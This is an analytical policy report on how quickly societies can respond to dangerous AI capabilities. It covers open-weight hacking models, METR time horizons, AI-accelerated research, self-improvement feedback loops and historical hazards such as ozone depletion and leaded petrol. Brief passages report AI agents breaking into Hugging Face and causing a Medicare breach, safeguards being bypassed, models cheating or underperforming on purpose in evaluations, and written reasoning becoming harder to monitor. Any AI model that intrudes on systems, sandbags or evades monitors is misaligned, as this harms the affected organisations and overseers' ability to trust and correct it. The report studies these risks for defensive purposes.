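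On 17 September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic went further on 29 September, comparing it with Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks without human help. They also reported that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards didn't work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that contrast, and a reputational interest in showing that it was right to be cautious in April. But the two assessments don't conflict, because a model can be the best open-weight model for hacking and build complete attacks without being as reliable as Mythos Preview.

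GLM-5.3 was probably slightly less capable than Mythos Preview, but it was close enough to end the window before others could carry out some of the attacks that Anthropic had feared. Its success against six versions of Firefox is stronger evidence of this than any benchmark score, though it failed against Chrome. The two September assessments gave no extra warning, because anyone could already download the model about three weeks before the first one.

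Defenders may have had even less time to prepare for ordinary crime. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds most criminal groups back, so they could gain more from a fairly good model that works privately on many tasks, such as breaking into a network, staying there and spreading through it. If Saxe is right, defenders had the 70 days between the Mythos announcement and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Attackers were experimenting with open-source AI agents by August, when Axios reported that researchers had found them in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

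### Leaving attack material out of training

A developer can try to publish a model without its most dangerous skills by leaving cyberattack material out of the training. Suppose a new model would have scored 90% on a hacking test, its predecessor scored 30%, and leaving the material out lowers the new model's score to 80%.

The developer has then given up 10 points of a 60-point improvement, or a sixth. If the improvement took three months at a steady pace, 10 points corresponds to about 15 days of progress, which is a small gain in lead time. Much of a model's hacking ability presumably comes from general skill at programming and long tasks, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

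The same result is more encouraging when measured by the model's failure rate, which doubled from 10% to 20%. In an attack with ten steps that must all succeed, that change at each step would cut the overall chance of success from 35% to 11%. This would slow down a novice, but someone with the skill to retrain the model could put some of the missing material back, and nobody can stop them from trying once the weights are public.

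### What to do with the lag

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments should use the time before others have the same capability to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls this time an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen society against it. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models.

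Toner's argument depends on the falling costs that Pilz and colleagues described. Chip controls can help limit who builds the most advanced models, since those need enormous computing clusters. But misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year. If costs fall threefold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. Authorities that began by watching a few large companies would eventually have to watch thousands of small ones. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with enough land becomes a suspect.

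Toner would use the buffer to build practical defences. In computer security, these include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery from a major attack. In biology, she suggests DNA screening, adaptable vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. After Mythos, Lawfare similarly urged governments to harden systems for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

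The most serious objection is that the buffer is too short for this work. GLM-5.3 arrived after less than five months, and open-source maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Biological defences take years to build. When defenders are that far behind, delaying others from getting the capability by a month helps as much as finishing the defences a month sooner, and is sometimes easier.

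Toner accepts much of this. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread, as well as better forecasts that let preparation start sooner, and says adaptation could fail if AI advances very fast. But she rejects plans to stop a capability from ever spreading. When she presses people who talk about nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of only a year or two. The disagreement is then about how long a delay is worth its drawbacks, and the delay should be longer for biology than for hacking because the defences take much longer to build.

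Toner also points out that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to being an example, because a skilled group could in principle have given GLM-5.2 similar extra training without any announcement to warn defenders. She doesn't apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because defenders have little experience of adapting to those.

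Another view is that restrictions should wait until something goes wrong. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one has begun. He expects criminals to do limited damage with open models before they can do enormous damage, and governments to act after the limited damage. He expects the same in biology, with AI making attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

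Alexander's own best counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI moves fast, so nobody may attempt an attack in between. If attempts happen at random, on average r times a year, and the period between mild and extreme danger lasts t years, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − exp(−rt).

If there is one attempt every two years, the chance of at least one during a one-year period is only 39%. Alexander thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent, and with five a year the chance would be over 99%. He may be right, but people would have to recognise a small attack as AI-assisted before it could serve as a warning. A ban introduced afterwards also wouldn't remove the copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. His approach is more convincing for hacking, where attacks are common and a first disaster would probably be survivable.

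Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails had stopped American models from helping, Axios reported. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data elsewhere, and no developer can withdraw the model during an emergency, as happened to users of Fable 5 in June. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total are of high or critical severity. It has also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

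The benefit is greatest where defenders lack a capable tool, as Hugging Face did. It is smaller for finding flaws in open-source software, where maintainers already receive about seven times as many reports a day as they can fix. An open model that writes and tests reliable fixes would help them more than one that finds more flaws.

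## How faster AI research would shorten the warning

AI models keep improving while defenders prepare a response. A safeguard that would have been strong enough when the evidence first appeared may be too weak by the time it is in place, and this becomes more likely the faster models improve.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. According to METR (2026), they had doubled every 196 days (about 6.4 months) between 2019 and 2025.

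If the doubling time is d and a response takes R, the time horizon grows during the response by a factor of 2^(R/d).

| Response takes | Growth if horizons double every 196 days | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.6-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 years (a slow law) | 48-fold | About 1,000-fold |

Faster growth also shortens the warning window. Suppose the first evidence of a danger appears two doublings of the time horizon before models can do serious harm, and the response takes 8 months. At the old pace, the window is 12.9 months and the response is ready 4.9 months early. At the new pace, the window is 7.2 months and the same response is 0.8 months late. To be in time, defenders would need their first evidence when the time horizon is less than a quarter of the dangerous level, compared with a little over two fifths at the old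 pace.

### How far the trend can be extended

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and fitting a curve to the model's success rate on the same tasks. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or hacking, and a computer can score the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these people know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours and might take an experienced employee much less. Models also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a computer scores it.

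The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. At the current pace, they would reach 86 hours, or about two working weeks, in six months and about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, in three years. METR counts something as a single task only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts. Very few such tasks can occupy one person for 14 years, and nobody could time people doing them. This thousandfold increase is therefore a poor forecast, but it does suggest that a law that takes three years to enact will apply to models very unlike the ones its drafters knew.

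Even within the range that METR can measure, equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time makes little difference over six months, when the horizon would grow between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold, but over three years the growth could be anywhere from about 550-fold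 to 2,200-fold.

A harsher criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing.

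Naam is right that real work is harder, but the 80% standard probably exaggerates the difference. If 15% of staff requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. OpenAI's figures for October suggest that its agents had an internal 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. That is still a big gap, and anyone planning a response should treat METR's horizon as a measure of performance on tasks with clear answers.

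Hacking is often that kind of task, because an attack on a program either works or doesn't. Biology depends more on laboratory work, which METR's tasks don't cover. The 3.6-month figure is therefore a much better guide to the danger from hacking than to the danger from biology.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

AI may be speeding up its own development, which could shorten the doubling time further. Until recently the public evidence for this was poor. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its staff, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

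METR then made its own assessment between 12 August and 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to interview some 15 Anthropic employees and study internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

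METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and called this guess substantially uncertain. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Other ways of analyzing the scores gave a pace of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A defender who had counted on a year of progress at the old pace before some danger arrived would have 10.9 months at 1.1 times that pace, 8.6 at 1.4, 6.3 at 1.9 and 4.1 at 2.9. Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers easily.

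The public can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a legitimate worry, since rivals would want details of how to speed up research. But much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

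Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by observing a large speed-up or by expecting one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

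### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has published more about its own research, in two reports with the same main title. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 6 September and announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the figure measures activity, a good deal of which may be wasted.

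The second, OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed about 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models.

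These tasks came from researchers' real work, which makes them more informative than a benchmark, but the measurement also has weaknesses. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' work.

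The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI evidently finds the agents worth running, but nearly quadrupling their use doesn't make research four times as fast.

### The feedback loop

The most serious possibility is that each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), researcher Tom Davidson divides this loop into three stages, asking how much extra research labour a better model provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power stays the same, and how much the extra effort improves the next model.

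The stages can be written as three numbers. Suppose each doubling of ability gives a doublings of research labour, each doubling of labour gives b doublings of useful effort, and each doubling of all the effort spent so far gives c doublings of ability. If r = a × b × c, each doubling of accumulated effort takes

2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

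Small differences in r greatly change how long the doublings take. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take five years when r is 1 and ten years when r is 0.8. When r is 1.5, they take about 20 months, and the last five take only three months in total. In that case, a response that takes six months to prepare and is begun after the fifth doubling would be ready three months after the tenth.

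Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic makes such a loop more likely. Recent models have added much more research labour than he expected, and the effort seems to have produced slightly more progress than he expected. He considers the middle stage the most doubtful and thinks the outcome is still uncertain.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, that a leading company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

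| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

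The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all extend a short period of unusually fast progress, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of the speed-up implied by METR's figures below 4%. The group deserves credit for changing its mind quickly, but a model that was so far off in November could easily be wrong about 2027. OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

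### What could slow the loop

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and a thousand AI researchers with the computing budget of a hundred may spend most of their time waiting. In the example, a could be 2.5, b 0.6 and c 1, which makes r 1.5. If a shortage of computing power reduced b to 0.32, r would fall to 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

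Some economists expect this limit to apply almost immediately. Davidson thinks the acceleration at Anthropic rules out their view, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without faster growth in computation. The limit could still apply later.

Large experiments are also slow, and adding labour doesn't shorten a long training run. Some improvements may appear only when developers train much bigger models, and AI researchers couldn't find those by running many small tests.

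Then there is the work that AI can't do. If AI makes a share s of research k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If AI speeds up 60% of the work tenfold, research as a whole goes 2.2 times as fast. Doing that 60% instantly would raise the figure only to 2.5, whereas speeding up 90% of the work tenfold would raise it to 5.3. The overall speed-up therefore depends mostly on how much of the work AI can take over. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

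AI models are probably still weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes similar judgement, and it is harder to train by trial and error because it can take a long time to learn whether a choice was good.

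Given these limits, it is far from certain that years would shrink to months. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't test that conclusion. The warning would shrink even without a runaway loop. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, with no further acceleration after that.

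### A window inside the company

An AI model can speed up research without being released, so the time to respond to this capability can pass while the model is still inside the company that built it. That time runs out when models improve too fast for people to assess one before the next arrives. This can happen without anyone outside the company being hacked or injured, so the incident-reporting laws in California and New York would probably not require a report. California requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal models, but at the current pace, time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) grow by almost 80% between summaries.

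Outsiders who see only public models get a misleading picture of how much AI progress has accelerated. Including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also rules out the explanation that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

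Anthropic also gave different accounts to public and private readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. It thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

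When AI progress is faster, the same delay in announcing a model leaves the public further behind. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. At the current pace, time horizons grow by 30% in 42 days. If they doubled every month, they would grow 2.6-fold in that time, and the public would be seeing a much older generation of AI without knowing it.

Restricting one dangerous model may not slow AI research much. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra in August, the computing power it devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

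The effect on the misuse window depends on who speeds up. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months of ordinary progress away for the leading developer and 17 months away for a developer that will publish its weights, which leaves a window of 5 months. If both double their pace, they arrive after 6 and 8.5 months, and the window shrinks to 2.5 months. If only the leader doubles its pace, the window grows to 11 months, and defenders have more time as long as the leader tells them what it has found. That larger window seems unlikely to last, since other developers can also use AI, including downloadable models, for their research.

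### Where AI speeds up the response

Defenders also use AI, which already saves them a great deal of time in searching, drafting and checking. Models have found software flaws much faster than people could, and they can write many of the fixes.

AI also helps people test other AI. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that this review helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. METR also uses language models to flag suspicious runs in its time-horizon tests. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and several people review the flagged runs.

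As long as AI can't design useful evaluations, building the tests will speed up less than running them. AISI took five months to build the tests for Zero Energy.

How much time AI saves depends on how much of the response it can do. The table below assumes that AI does its part of three responses ten times as fast. For the software flaw, AI speeds up the 14 days of writing a fix, but not the 4 days of shipping it or the average of 56 days it takes to install. For the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, it speeds up the 180 days of analysis and publication, but not the 57 days in the laboratory before them. For California's SB 53, it speeds up an assumed 30 days of drafting.

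| Response | Days now | Days with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a software flaw | 74 | 61 | 17% |
| Laboratory trial with novices | 237 | 75 | 68% |
| Passing SB 53 | 359 | 332 | 8% |

If AI progress doubles in speed and the window halves, a response has to take half as long to take up the same share of the window. Only the laboratory trial is estimated to speed up that much, and that estimate is optimistic because other scientists still have to review the findings.

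The remaining steps are hard to automate for different reasons. Legislatures are slow partly because members need to hear objections and persuade each other, and they would still have to approve a law that an AI wrote in a minute. A hospital can install a fix on a machine only when it can do without that machine for an hour. Laboratory cells take time to grow, and a vaccine factory needs buildings, equipment and trained staff. AI could help plan all of this, but planning is usually a small part of the work.

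Checking could become much faster if people let one AI approve another's work. METR's review of GPT-5 worked partly because the model wrote its reasoning down, and newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Until people have a better way to tell whether an AI reviewer has missed something, they will have to repeat some of its checks, and that part of the response will take about as long as it does now.

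## How quickly past technological hazards were met

Responses to some earlier technological hazards were also slow. For six well-known hazards of the past century or so, the time from first evidence to an effective response ranged from four and a half months to 99 years. In the table, "effect" is the date the main measure was in place, which may be long before the harm ended.

| Hazard | First evidence | Verification | Decision | Effect | Slowest stage |
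|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | June 1974: chemists' warning | May 1985: report of the ozone hole | September 1987: treaty | 2010: worldwide phase-out | Effect, 23 years |
| Recombinant DNA | June 1973: biologists' concern | February 1975: Asilomar meeting | July 1974: voluntary pause | June 1976: US guidelines | Effect, 23 months |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: first reports | 11 January 2020: genetic sequence | 23 January 2020: Wuhan lockdown | 2 December 2020: vaccine | Effect, 10 months |
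| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018: first crash | December 2018: regulator's risk estimate | 13 March 2019: US grounding | Same day | Decision, about 3 months |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1 June 2017: private report | June 2017: working demonstrations | Mid-2017: plan for joint fixes | January 2018: coordinated fixes | Effect, about 6 months |
| Leaded petrol | 1922: scientists' warnings | 1965: evidence of widespread contamination | 1973: first US limits | July 2021: last national sale | Effect, 48 years |

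In five of the six cases, putting the response into effect was the slowest stage, partly because the table counts a response as complete only when the last country has acted or the product is finished. Rich countries had phased out ozone-destroying chemicals by 1996, so for them the treaty took longer to reach (13 years) than to carry out (under 9). Of the six completed responses, only the Boeing grounding would have fit within the 143 days between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

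### Ozone depletion

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts that in 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues found that, for two common CFCs, nearly all the gas ever produced was still in the atmosphere, and saw "no conceivable hazard" in this. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this persistence was dangerous because the gases would eventually reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

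The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning, according to Morrisette's *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*. The rest of the response took much longer. The UN Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline* shows that the international plan of 1977 called only for research and monitoring. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual ozone loss of 5% to 7%, and the public lost interest.

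The spray-can ban and the treaty are useful to compare because they responded to the same hazard and the same early evidence. It took one government 4 years to ban a single use for which other propellants were already on sale, and dozens of governments 13 years to agree on a treaty covering every major use.

Meanwhile, spring ozone over Halley, a British research station in Antarctica, had been falling unnoticed since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* reports that Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers, at first took the decline for a local peculiarity. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as possible errors.

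The forecasts had missed the Antarctic ozone hole because they came from models of a different latitude. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, pointed out that the usual models described conditions at 30° north and predicted only small changes for at least a decade. People had accepted the results as global estimates by default.

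After the paper came out in May 1985, governments could move fairly quickly because they had already agreed how to proceed. The Vienna Convention, which 28 countries had negotiated by March 1985, let UNEP start talks on a binding agreement, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Formal negotiations began in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The resulting Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to cut their use of CFCs. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* describes this speed as remarkable, since the affected industries were worth more than $350 billion in the United States alone.

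Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. David Fahey, who took part in that year's research flights over Antarctica, told E&E News for *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* that there were still several competing theories at the time. The flights provided the pivotal evidence that chlorine was responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, dates the proof to March 1988, after which governments quickly strengthened the treaty. They had acted on a serious suspicion, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, and had written an agreement they could tighten later.

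The atmosphere has responded much more slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts the expected return of Antarctic ozone to its 1980 level at about 2066, 79 years after the treaty. The American atmospheric agency, NOAA (2026), reported in November that unusual weather had made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying gas as in 2000.

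The treaty also had gaps. It exempted CFCs and similar substances that factories use to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study estimating that about 3.6% escapes and that these leaks could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) had already warned in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that unexpected new emissions were undermining the treaty. A response can therefore become less effective after it is in place, so its effects need continued monitoring.

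### Recombinant DNA

In June 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that researchers could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that an experiment could accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and they apparently did.

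In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended stricter containment for riskier recombinant DNA experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into guidelines by June 1976, three years after scientists raised the hazard at the 1973 Gordon Conference. The lead time could also be counted as five years, because Paul Berg had postponed one of his experiments in 1971 after colleagues objected.

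This was a rare case of scientists stopping before anybody was hurt. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that a pause delayed their work by only some months, and that the people who had to stop understood the danger. The authorities later relaxed many of the rules as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. The guidelines were binding only on researchers with federal money, the same limitation as in the American DNA screening policy of 2026.

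### COVID-19 and the 7-1-7 target

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, 11 days after Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. China locked down the city on 23 January, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency a week later. The United States restricted travel from China from 2 February. Most European governments waited until March to close schools and shops, although reports about Wuhan had been public since January.

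That delay was expensive. If infections double every three days, each week of waiting means about five times as many when the measures begin.

The first volunteer received Moderna's experimental Covid-19 vaccine 65 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. On 2 December 2020, 326 days after the sequence came out, Britain became the first country to authorise a vaccine on the basis of a large trial. Russia had approved one in August without waiting for such a trial. Most of the time between the first Moderna injection and Britain's authorisation went into trials and manufacturing.

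Public-health experts have since proposed a standard called 7-1-7 for the early stages of a response. Under it, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible authorities within 1 day, and complete the first response measures within another 7 days. These measures include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and treating patients.

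Aaron Bochner and colleagues tested the standard against 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and published the results in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2023.

| Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notify within 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Respond within 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) |

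If success at each stage had been independent of the others, about 19% of events would have met all three targets. The actual share was higher, so a country that handled one stage of an event well was more likely to handle the others well. Nearly three-quarters of events missed at least one target, even though the field had laboratories, trained investigators and long experience of outbreaks.

The standard sets a separate deadline for each delay, which makes it easy to see who was late. In the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI would have had one deadline for noticing what its agent had done and another for then telling Australia.

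### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots clearer instructions for such an emergency.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first accident, and killed 157 people.

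If crashes happened at random at the estimated rate, the chance of at least one in 132 days would be 11% to 17%. The calculated chance was even lower because the fleet was still small. The FAA may have been unlucky, but its estimate also assumed that nearly all crews would handle the fault correctly. A test of an AI model's safeguards can go wrong in the same way if it relies on people noticing an alarm and responding as planned.

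China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash. European regulators did the same on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Each could act alone, and each grounding put more pressure on the rest to follow. The US kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months while Boeing and the FAA repaired and checked the software. When an authority can stop a hazard at once, the repair can take longer without risking another accident.

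### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in computer processors that can let a program read other programs' data, including passwords. Meltdown affected most Intel processors made since 1995, so it went undetected for about 22 years. Several research teams then discovered the flaws independently within a short time of each other.

A Google researcher, Jann Horn, reported the first findings privately to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies and the makers of major operating systems planned to release their fixes together on 9 January 2018. Google waited longer than the customary 90 days to publish the findings because so many products needed repairs. By the new year, outsiders had worked out much of the problem from unusual changes to the Linux operating system, and the companies went public on 3 January, 216 days after Horn's report.

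Limiting the work to a small group kept the secret for seven months, but left out people who needed to prepare. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the public disclosure. Some of the fixes slowed computers, and in late January Intel advised customers to stop installing one set of updates because it caused unexpected restarts. Researchers kept finding related flaws for years.

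The companies would probably have more trouble keeping such a secret now. A model that can turn a published change in a browser's code into an attack within a day could also examine suspicious changes to an operating system.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Scientists warned the US Public Health Service about the compound in 1922, but leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. Several places banned the petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales in spring 1925.

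A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for several months. A study that short could detect acute poisoning but was poorly suited to finding harm that builds up over a lifetime. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, although it recommended further study in case wider use caused problems it had missed. Sales resumed, and industry funded much of the research for decades afterward.

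In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people's bodies contained far more lead than was natural. The United States set its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. New cars soon needed unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruins catalytic converters. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

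### What the fast cases shared

The next table compares the six cases on four features that might explain a quick response. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Response | Few actors | Ready substitute | One authority could act alone | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding the 737 MAX | Yes | Yes, other aircraft | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing Spectre and Meltdown | Fairly few | Partly | No | No |
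| COVID-19 lockdowns | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pausing DNA experiments | Yes | Yes, other research | No | No |
| Ozone treaty | Few manufacturers, many governments | Partly | No | Partly |
| Ending leaded petrol | Few manufacturers, many governments | Yes, at a higher cost | Yes, within each country | Not for most of the period |

None of these features is present in every fast case, and leaded petrol had two or three of them during its slowest decades. Few companies made the lead compound, and engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol also prevented knocking, but the manufacturers preferred lead, which was cheap and could be patented. Having few actors speeds up a response if those actors want to respond or somebody can force them to. Otherwise, it may make it easier for them to organise against a response.

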